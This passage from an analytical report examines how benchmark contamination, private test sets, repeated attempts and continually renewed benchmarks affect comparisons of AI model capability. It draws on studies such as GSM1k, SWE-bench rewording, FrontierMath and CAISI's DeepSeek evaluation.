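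The evaluator also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to given text. Lau and colleagues note that major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to them, so an outsider often can't run the test on a commercial frontier model, though the model's provider can.

### Twin tests

An evaluator can test for contamination by writing new questions that resemble the benchmark's and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new questions.

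The classic example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school-level maths problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept private. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they reported that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. An earlier version of the paper put the largest drop at 13 points. Most of the leading models of the day showed little or no drop.

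With about 1,200 questions in one test and 1,319 in the other, the difference between scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is well beyond what chance would usually produce. The cause is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to show larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Training on similar questions and small differences in difficulty could explain part of the rest.

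Frontier models later scored close to the maximum on school-level maths, which left little room for a difference between their scores on old and new questions. The method is still used in tests built on newer material. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that rebuilding a test is costly and that the new questions can also leak once published.

### Reworded tasks

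Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Chen and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified by changing what a coding agent sees while leaving the bug intact. They paraphrased the bug description, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. They used existing tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still had the bug.

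| Model | Original | Description paraphrased | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's scores come from the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop of 14.4 points is not directly comparable with the others.

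Paraphrasing the description barely changed the models' scores, but changing names in the code lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. In one case, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same repair. An evaluator who had tested only the paraphrase might have concluded that the benchmark was uncontaminated.

Unfamiliar names could also make a task harder for a model that had never seen the project. To check, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to 110 problems that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes. They conclude that the changes do not make the tasks intrinsically harder.

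This control is too small to support that conclusion firmly, because it covers only one model, which solved 19 of the 110 problems. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five problems, and chance could hide that. Even if the control is right, the method can't distinguish memory of particular bugs from familiarity with famous projects. The drop on SWE-bench Verified is still good evidence that scores on these projects overstate how the models would do on less familiar code, which is what matters for comparing general capability.

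### Estimating whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference methods estimate whether a given text was part of a model's training data. The simplest method flags any text that the model finds easy to predict. This can wrongly flag simple text that the model never saw, because any good model can predict a dull legal notice. A well-known refinement, Min-K%, scores only the least predictable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few that the model finds very unlikely. Another refinement compares how well the model predicts the text with how small the text becomes under ordinary file compression.

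Lau and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same 11 open models, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The last column below gives the share of training collections each method detected while wrongly flagging 5% of the other collections.

| Method | Access needed | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of prediction | Token probabilities | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 0.599 | 13.4% |
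| Comparison with file compression | Token probabilities | 0.759 | 14.7% |
| CoDeC (effect of related texts) | Token probabilities | 0.961 | 69.8% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Generated text only | 0.952 | 89.3% |

Even the best of these rates can mislead. If an auditor checks 100 collections, ten of which were in the training data, a method that detects 89.3% of contaminated collections and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about nine of the ten and four or five of the other 90. About a third of the flags would be wrong, compared with more than three-quarters for Min-K%.

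Lau and colleagues' method and CoDeC both measure how related texts affect a model's predictions. A few examples from a collection the model has never seen teach it something and improve its predictions, but examples from a collection it has memorised tend to make them worse. Lau and colleagues have the model predict the next token at 16 places in each document, once with related texts from the same collection and once without. They count only the places where the related texts turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. The score is the share of these changes that went from right to wrong.

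In one patent text that a model had trained on, the related texts helped at 2 places and hurt at 11. The score is the share of these places where they hurt, which here is 85%. In a newer patent, they helped at 10 places and hurt at 1, a score of 9%. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests to the model, so it is cheap enough for an outsider to run.

### Can membership inference amount to proof?

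Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) argue that contamination can't be shown in a particular model, in the position paper *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An accusation is convincing only if false alarms are known to be rare. Measuring their rate requires knowing how the same model would have scored the text if its developer had left it out of training, and nobody is going to train a second frontier model to find that out.

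To evaluate membership inference, researchers usually compare texts from the training data with texts published after training ended. The newer texts also differ in subject, vocabulary and the dates they mention. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2025) showed that simple classifiers could often separate the two groups better than membership inference did, without using the model. A high AUC may therefore reflect the age of the texts rather than whether the model was trained on them.

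Zhang and colleagues accept some evidence that avoids this problem. A benchmark's publisher could write 1,000 equally plausible random strings and include one, chosen at random and called a canary, in the published files. A model that wasn't trained on those files would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the canary a higher probability than the other 999 strings. They also accept word-for-word reproduction of a text too long to guess. The order test uses the same logic as the canary when the published order was chosen at random.

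Lau and colleagues' audits answer the objection better than other methods that need only generated text, but they do not refute it. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison texts are newer than the training data, but argue that age alone would not easily explain why related texts make predictions worse on seen material. That is a reasonable argument for the method's design, but the rate of false alarms for a particular commercial model is still unknown.

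The method also failed on the models most relevant here. Lau and colleagues applied it to Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were unusable. For the other three, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU, which is widely reproduced on the web, scored no higher than the new texts on any of the five models.

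This is partly because frontier models already predict well-known text almost perfectly, so related texts change few predictions. The audit needs a feature that lets the user begin the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn it for newer models. Lau and colleagues call the frontier audits exploratory and write that evidence from a model's outputs alone can't prove training on specific data.

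### Traces that later training conceals

A provider's last training steps can also hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Existing methods could at first detect benchmark questions included in an early round of fine-tuning, but a short period of reinforcement learning then weakened most of the signals while the score stayed inflated. When the researchers instead trained a finished reasoning model on the questions and worked solutions as a last step, most methods did little better than guessing.

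Lau and colleagues found that their signal mostly survived further training. At worst, the AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.859. But they tested older and smaller models, using fine-tuning and a simpler way of training on human preferences. They also looked for pretraining texts, whereas the work on reasoning models concerned test questions added after pretraining. Current frontier models receive a great deal of reinforcement learning, so finding no contamination in one of them is only weak evidence that there is none.

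### Can evaluators remove memory from a score?

If detection and prevention both fail, evaluators might try to suppress what the model has memorized while it answers and treat the new score as a measure of its real ability. Researchers test such methods by applying them to a deliberately contaminated model and comparing its scores with those of a clean version. They have usually counted equal average scores as success.

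Hou and colleagues show why matching a clean model's average score is not enough to establish that treatment has removed the effects of contamination. Suppose a clean model would solve every question on a test 60% of the time. After treatment, the contaminated model solves half of the questions 80% of the time and the other half 40%. Both models average 60%, but the treatment has corrected none of the questions, and the average absolute difference per question is still 20 points.

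To fix this, they sample many answers to each question, compare the two models question by question, and average the absolute differences. They first group the questions by how often the clean model solves them, so that many questions it almost never solves can't dominate the result. They report that, by this measure, earlier methods restored much less than their developers had claimed.

In a legal dispute, nobody has a clean version of the candidate for comparison, so an evaluator could not tell whether a treatment had removed the right amount of memory or had damaged the model's real ability. Effects can also cancel out in twin tests. If the new questions are slightly easier, they could offset the loss of remembered answers, so equal scores on the old and new tests do not prove that the old test was clean.

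### Which results could count as proof?

A result can prove that a model was exposed to a benchmark if any other explanation would require an extraordinary coincidence and those who dispute the result can check it. Few available methods meet this standard.

| Evidence | Could it prove exposure or copying? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in the training data | Yes | The model may have forgotten them |
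| Long, unguessable wording reproduced from memory | Yes, for that text | It may come from a source other than the benchmark |
| Preference for a randomly chosen order or string | Yes, at a known rate of false alarms | The model may have learned no answers |
| Transcript of an agent copying a solution | Yes, for that task | The model may not have needed it |
| Lower score on a twin or reworded test | No | Differences in difficulty, practice or familiarity |
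| Membership inference without a planted string | No | Unknown rate of false alarms |

Weaker signs of contamination can reinforce one another. If a model recalls file names, scores lower when the files are renamed, and does worse on newer problems, it is sensible to assume contamination as a working hypothesis. But these signs aren't fully independent, because deep familiarity with a project could produce all three. The absence of such signs is even weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

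Proof of exposure also doesn't show how much a score should change, because a few recalled repairs don't provide any of the quantities in the exposure formula. For a parity finding, a twin test may be more useful than a proven leak, even though it leaves the cause of a score gap uncertain. If a candidate scores 80% on a public test and 68% on equally difficult new questions, the provider has good grounds to say the 80% overstates its model's ability, whatever the reason. The reference model has to answer the new questions too, since its public score may be just as inflated.

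## Do private test sets protect a comparison?

A private test set is a set of questions that its owner keeps from the public and, if it is held securely, from the developers whose models it tests. A developer can't train a model on questions that only the owner has seen, so secrecy is the simplest defence against contamination, and the owners of several hard benchmarks rely on it. Keeping the questions from developers is difficult, however, because testing a model requires sending it the questions, and most frontier models run only on computers that their developers control.

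### What an owner can hide

Some owners hide only the answers. This stops a developer from copying the answer key, but the developer can still hire experts to solve the questions, or run a strong model many times and keep its most common answer. Solving 50 research-level problems at two days each would take a specialist 100 working days, which a large AI company could easily pay for.

Other owners hide the questions too, then test models through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text to a model and get replies. This sends every question to the provider's servers, and encryption protects it only in transit because the provider has to decrypt it for the model to read. The provider also receives the model's attempted answer, but not the correct one. That limits the immediate damage, since Kocyigit and colleagues found that training on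 source texts without their translations had little effect. But a provider that kept the questions could work out the answers later.

The strictest arrangement is to run the model on hardware where the developer can't see the questions. The evaluator needs the model's parameters for this. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, but the provider of a closed model would have to put its parameters, which are its most valuable asset, on someone else's machines.

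| What the owner hides | Example | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 | Every question |
| Questions and answers, with testing through an API | ARC Prize's semi-private set | The questions, once a test has begun |
| Questions and answers, with testing on the evaluator's hardware | ARC Prize's fully private set | The score |

An evaluator can test an open model without showing anyone the questions, but normally has to show them to the developer of a closed model. In a dispute under the AI Act, the candidate model may well be open and the reference model closed. Any leak would then inflate only the reference model's score, which would help a provider argue that its own model is behind.

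### ARC Prize's two private sets

Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation divides its abstract puzzles into public tasks, a semi-private set and a fully private set. It tests commercial frontier models on the semi-private set through their providers' APIs. It restricts the fully private set to a few trusted parties and uses it to rank entries in its prize competition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-2*, a description for people who download the puzzles, rates the probability of leakage as low for the semi-private set and almost zero for the fully private one. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the 120 tasks in the fully private set "theoretically free from leakage".

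The best-protected tasks don't help compare closed frontier models, because competition entries have to be self-contained. The 2025 rules also limited entries to about $50 of computing time, while testing a frontier model on the semi-private set may cost up to $10,000.

For the semi-private set, the foundation requires providers to agree to zero data retention, meaning they keep none of the text they receive. It also switches off web search during tests, since a search query could expose part of a task. It limits the number of models it tests, partly to reduce exposure, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. AI companies are among its donors, but the foundation says that donors get no privileged access to either set and that it discloses all donations. It can remove results and bar a company that breaks the rules. However, an outsider can't easily verify that a provider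 has deleted the questions, and the foundation accepts that limited leakage may occur over time.

To detect leakage, the foundation tracks the difference between models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so those scores are more likely to be inflated. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

This check has several weaknesses. With 120 tasks in each set and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a modest leak would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The foundation accepts outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores agree within 3 points. If the task results were independent, a system unaffected by leaks with a 50% success rate would pass only a little over a third of the time, although matching the difficulty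 of the two sets should improve its chances. The difference also shrinks when a test saturates, even without a leak, because two scores above 90% can't be far apart.

Training on the public tasks can also raise scores on the private ones. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, accuracy rose almost equally on the half used for training and the half held out, so an auditor who compared only the two final scores would have found nothing wrong.

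### FrontierMath's divided access

FrontierMath's problems are almost all unpublished, but OpenAI, whose models are tested on them, has most of them. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms.

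OpenAI's access became controversial after the company reported a record score for its model o3 from a test it had run itself, without Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems. In a statement that appears in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI also said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI may well have made that promise sincerely, but because it was unwritten, it would be weak evidence in a legal dispute.

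By March 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In the harder Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the material OpenAI had. The table shows Epoch AI's published results for three of these models. The percentages for GPT-5 Pro count every problem it solved in at least one of two runs.

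| Model and tier | Problems with solutions known to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro's result comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, the probability of a split that uneven would be about 3% by an exact test. Most likely, the held-out problems happen to be easier for these models.

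If the held-out problems are easier, scores on them can't rule out contamination either, because the lower difficulty could hide its effect. It would help to test another company's model on both the held-out problems and the ones OpenAI had, since that company had neither. If its scores showed the same pattern as OpenAI's, the difference would come from the problems. If it did relatively worse on the problems OpenAI had, OpenAI's access would be a plausible reason.

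The groups are also too small to reveal anything but a large effect. In Tiers 1–3, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so prior access could have added 10 points to OpenAI's score on the known problems without producing a statistically significant difference.

Testing a model on its developer's servers also means sending the developer the held-out questions. After technical trouble with the API, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on all 48 Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the 20 held-out questions to OpenAI's servers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used them, and only Epoch AI had the solutions. But from then on, keeping the questions private depended on how OpenAI handled the data, as well as on Epoch AI.

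The answer to a private question may still be publicly available. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to search for mathematical papers, so this was not cheating, but the problem tested something different from what its author intended.

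Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. They can read only 12 of the 338 problems in the current edition of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI had to find that test's errors itself. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The human review that followed found errors in 42%. By then, companies had quoted scores for well over a year on a test whose effective ceiling nobody knew, and a provider disputing a score could not have discovered the errors.

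### First Proof and tests that work once

Another way to protect a test is to write it, use it once and publish it. Eleven mathematicians did this in 2026 with First Proof, ten research problems from their own unpublished work. Because the problems had never appeared online, no model could have been trained on them. OpenAI worked on them for a week with an unreleased model and claimed that five of its ten solutions were probably correct. Experts needed days to check the proofs and soon questioned some that had looked credible.

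Ten problems are too few for a close comparison. If one model could solve 70% of such problems and another 50%, the expected gap would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21. When a developer runs the test itself, outsiders can't be sure how many attempts it made or how much its staff helped. Once the problems are public, a model released six months later can't take the test under the same conditions. A provider contesting the presumption would need the reference model's result from the original test, but its own model might not have existed then.

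Grading adds further uncertainty. Scientific American reports that the organisers of one mathematics test paid expert graders and brought them together at Harvard for two days. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were so close to the borderline that the final scores depended partly on judgement. On a ten-problem test, each such answer moves the score by 10 points.

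### Do private tests show a wider gap?

The best-documented government comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

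CAISI used nine benchmarks and describes two as held out and uncontaminated. One is ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model must translate a command-line program into another programming language.

| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
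| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
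| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 and 16 points on the two held-out tests but leads by an average of 0.7 points on the last six tests in the table. At first sight, this suggests that it memorised the public tests.

The other scores make that explanation doubtful. DeepSeek's model also trails by 14 points on the hacking exercises, which CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University and doesn't list as held out. More importantly, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. It trails Claude Opus 4.6 by an average of only 2.3 points on the last six tests, but by 19 on PortBench and 14 on the hacking exercises. The simplest explanation is that the last six tests are too easy to separate these models the way the harder tests do. Scores on several of the six are close to the maximum. Contamination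 may have contributed, but these scores don't show how much.

An evaluator would need a public and a private version of the same test to measure the effect of secrecy alone. ARC-AGI-2 has both, and the foundation matched them for difficulty. If DeepSeek's model scored much higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, and the American models did not, that would be evidence of contamination.

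CAISI took some useful precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. It ran the model on rented hardware, so it did not have to send PortBench to DeepSeek. CAISI's description of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks as uncontaminated is harder to accept, because it also notes that third parties may have seen some of them. Those third parties would mainly be the providers of closed models that the ARC Prize Foundation had tested, so any leak would probably favour the American models.

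The eight-month estimate also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It fitted the Rasch model to the results and weighted five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of these nine benchmarks that tests abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as the three mathematics competitions combined. On the resulting scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, which means Claude has about three times the odds of solving a given task. More weight on mathematics would narrow the gap.

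CAISI has an interest in the outcome as well. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of three DeepSeek models, it linked the work to American leadership in AI. That evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including private tests that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. CAISI also used both public and private tests in its preliminary cybersecurity evaluation of Kimi K3. An evaluator's national interest doesn't make its scores wrong, but outsiders can't check a private test for bias or faulty tasks. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench.

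### Leakage through repeated attempts

A developer can gain an advantage on a private test without seeing the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose ten versions would each solve 50% of all questions of a certain kind. On a test of 120 such questions, the standard error of each score is about 4.6 percentage points, so some versions will score higher than others by luck. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 57% on average.

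The expected exaggeration is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The table gives this exaggeration in percentage points for a true success rate of 50%.

| Questions in the test | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

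Versions of one model usually find the same questions hard, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best of ten scores would be about 5 points too high instead of 7. Besides selecting the best version, a developer could gradually fit the model to those 120 questions by keeping each change that raised the score and dropping each one that lowered it.

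A provider that wants to stay out of the systemic-risk class has the opposite incentive. The worst of its ten versions would score about 43% on average. If the reference model's developer had published its best of ten, two equally capable models would appear 14 points apart. That is about 2.2 standard errors by the usual formula, enough to look significant. The formula assumes one attempt by each model, so it is wrong when either side has chosen among several versions.

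The number of runs can affect the reported score even for a single version of a model. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two runs combined. A developer that counts a problem as solved if any run succeeds will report a higher score than one that reports a single run.

The ARC Prize competition addresses selection by using two test sets. Under the rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), entrants saw their semi-private scores on a live leaderboard, but the organisers scored the final entries on the fully private set only once, after the deadline. In the example above, the version that got 57% by luck would be expected to score 50% on fresh questions.

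The foundation's safeguards for frontier models are looser. It tells providers not to use its tests as a development tool, and it publishes the result of a single run without averaging. But it may test a model at several levels of reasoning effort, and anyone who quotes only the highest score is again choosing the best of several. The foundation promises to publish an unreleased model's results within 30 days of the model's release, which sets no clear deadline for versions that the provider tests but never releases. A complete record of attempts would have to include those versions, because a score's meaning depends on how many scores the provider could choose from.

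### Secrecy does not keep a test hard

FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated within 14 months, although nearly all of it was private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%, so it missed about one problem. The 2026 corrections removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back should remain. Unless OpenAI has since gained more access, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never been given. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the saturation.

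Akhtar and colleagues reached a similar view from their survey of 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public tests, and they advise test designers not to rely on secrecy for long-term protection. They attribute this to developers learning what kinds of questions a popular test contains and improving their models on them, even if the test itself never leaks.

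The explanation is reasonable, but the survey is weak evidence for it because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks had high or very high saturation. If private and public tests saturated at the same rate, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four private ones was saturated. So even the result most favourable to secrecy would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the index values uses more information than counting saturated tests, but four tests are too few to give a precise average. The survey doesn't settle whether secrecy delays saturation, and the claim in its abstract that public test data has no effect on saturation is too strong.

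The exposure formula can be used to estimate roughly how long secrecy could delay saturation. Suppose a model solves 95% of the questions it has seen in training. If 40% of a public test has leaked, the model scores 90% when its true success rate is about 87%. On a private test, its true rate would have to be 90%. Under the Rasch model, the difference is about 0.3 units of ability. At the pace of improvement seen on FrontierMath Tier 4, nearly half a unit a month, secrecy would delay saturation by less than a month. If 80% of the public test had leaked, the delay would be about three months. These figures are rough because corrections to the problems may have exaggerated that pace. The delay would be longer on a test where models improve more slowly.

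Keeping a test private matters much more early on, when models' true success rates are low and leaked questions can raise scores the most. On the hard 198-question test described earlier, leaked questions could hide a 24-point gap that a private test would show in full. Once both models can solve nearly every question, privacy makes little difference, and the test's owner has to write harder questions to tell the models apart.

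## Can tests that are continually renewed support a comparison over time?

The owner of a benchmark can keep replacing its questions instead of hiding them. The owner writes or collects new questions after the models have finished training, scores the models, then publishes the questions and eventually retires them. Outsiders can read the old questions and report errors, which they can't do with most of FrontierMath. But each edition is a different test, so equal scores from two dates don't necessarily mean equal ability.

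### How the main renewed tests work

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continually renewed test of general ability. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) did the same for programming, and *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) for multiple-choice questions about images. LiveMathematicianBench covers research mathematics.

| Test | Source of new items | Size | Renewal | Latest known state |
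|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Recent competitions, preprints, news and datasets, plus computer-generated puzzles | About 1,000 questions | About a sixth each month | 21 datasets in seven categories |
| LiveCodeBench | Contests on three programming sites | 1,055 problems, up from 511 in 2024 | In batches, with old problems kept | No problems newer than April 2025 |
| MMBench-Live | Recent web images with AI-written questions | About 5,900 questions | On demand, in 1–2 hours for about $30 | Released in 2026 |
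| LiveMathematicianBench | New mathematics preprints | Varies by month | Monthly | Last update 23 March 2026 |

The latest LiveBench figures come from *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance. As of 10 July 2026, LiveCodeBench's official repository had nothing newer than the April 2025 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru.

MathArena, a mathematics leaderboard, tests models on human competitions soon after the problems come out. Experts write the questions, but there are few of them. One paper of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 15 problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points.

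Even a large renewed test may have few questions that no developer could have seen. White and colleagues describe a plan in which each new sixth of LiveBench stays private for a month while the rest is public. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 70%, but its developer trained it on all the public questions and it solves 95% of those. It would score about 91% overall and about 70% on the private sixth. But the private sixth has only about 167 questions, so the gap between two models' scores on it has a standard error of about 5 points.

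Renewal also takes continuing work, and LiveCodeBench has become less informative since its renewal lapsed. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, the best model on 1 September 2026 scores 90.5% and the fifth 88.7%, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors. Vals AI considers the test saturated and has stopped running it on new models, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* lists it as not saturated. The ranking supports Vals AI's view, because GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scores 86.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of summer 2026, scores 82.6% and ranks 52nd. GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens per problem, which may explain part of the difference, but a test that ranks the older, smaller model higher is poor evidence of closeness to the frontier.

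### Scores before and after the training cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date of the newest material in its training data. Jain and colleagues record the date of the contest each problem came from, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cut-off.

The largest drop in the paper was for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model. It solved about 60% of the problems from the site LeetCode dated May 2023 and almost none from September, the month the paper gives for the DeepSeek models' release. Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems on average, but so large a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches OpenAI's stated cut-off. Codestral, a programming model, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

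A general rise in problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall over the same months. Scores on problems from a second site, AtCoder, stayed fairly level for all models, which suggests that the contamination was mostly in LeetCode material.

The newer problems also showed a much wider gap between two models that had looked similar. The fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+, an extended edition of the HumanEval programming test, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench problems from September 2023 onwards. LiveCodeBench is also harder than HumanEval+, so contamination may not explain all of the extra gap.

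### Uncertain dates and familiar questions

Many developers don't publish a cut-off date. In those cases, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safe as long as the developer doesn't update the model afterwards. A published cut-off can be too early, because it may describe only pretraining, and fine-tuning can use newer material.

Using a model's release date as the cutoff leaves fewer usable questions. LiveCodeBench grew by about 50 problems a month between mid-2024 and April 2025, so a model released at the start of February 2025 would have about 150 safe problems. Two models scoring around 80% on those problems would have to differ by more than 9 points for the gap to be statistically significant. For models released after April 2025, the test has no safe problems.

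Questions used to compare two models have to be newer than both models' training data. If the reference model's training data ends in January and the candidate's in June, a question from March is new to the reference model, but the candidate may have seen it. Jain and colleagues found contamination in DeepSeek's models, so they tested all models only on problems from September 2023 onwards. Even questions written in July may favour the candidate if they concern recent news or software, because its training data ends five months later.

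New questions can also closely resemble old ones. A program generates some of LiveBench's puzzles, and a developer could use a similar program to produce thousands of training examples. Training on retired editions could well raise scores on the next one, just as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half.

### When AI models write the new questions

Liu and colleagues built MMBench-Live to resemble an older image test, MMBench, as closely as possible. Their software first describes the old test's tasks and the kinds of image they use. It then searches for new images, revising a query if fewer than seven of the first ten results are suitable. For each image, AI models write a question, an answer and a plan for working out the answer. Other tools carry out the plan, for example by detecting objects or reading text in the image. The software keeps the question only if a language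 model that can't see the image reaches the same answer from the tools' results.

People who checked samples of the questions found that 96% of the answers in the answer key were correct. The highest score a model can effectively reach is therefore about 96%, unless it can guess the key's wrong answers.

The choice of AI model for building the test may affect which model ranks first. Liu and colleagues made one edition mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and another in which Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL replaced it in describing the tasks and finding images. They ran the same six models on both editions. Qwen3-VL rose from third place on the first edition, with 80.4%, to first place on the second, with 82.5%, while the other five models all scored 2.2 to 3.1 points lower on the second. With thousands of questions, luck is an unlikely explanation, but one such result can't prove that a model has an advantage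 on tests it helped to build.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that rankings were largely stable, and average scores on the two new editions correlate with those on the original MMBench at 0.89 and 0.91. But these correlations cover only six models, all small, and the top of a ranking can change even when the overall correlation is high. The top is also where a finding that a model matches the frontier would need the most precision.

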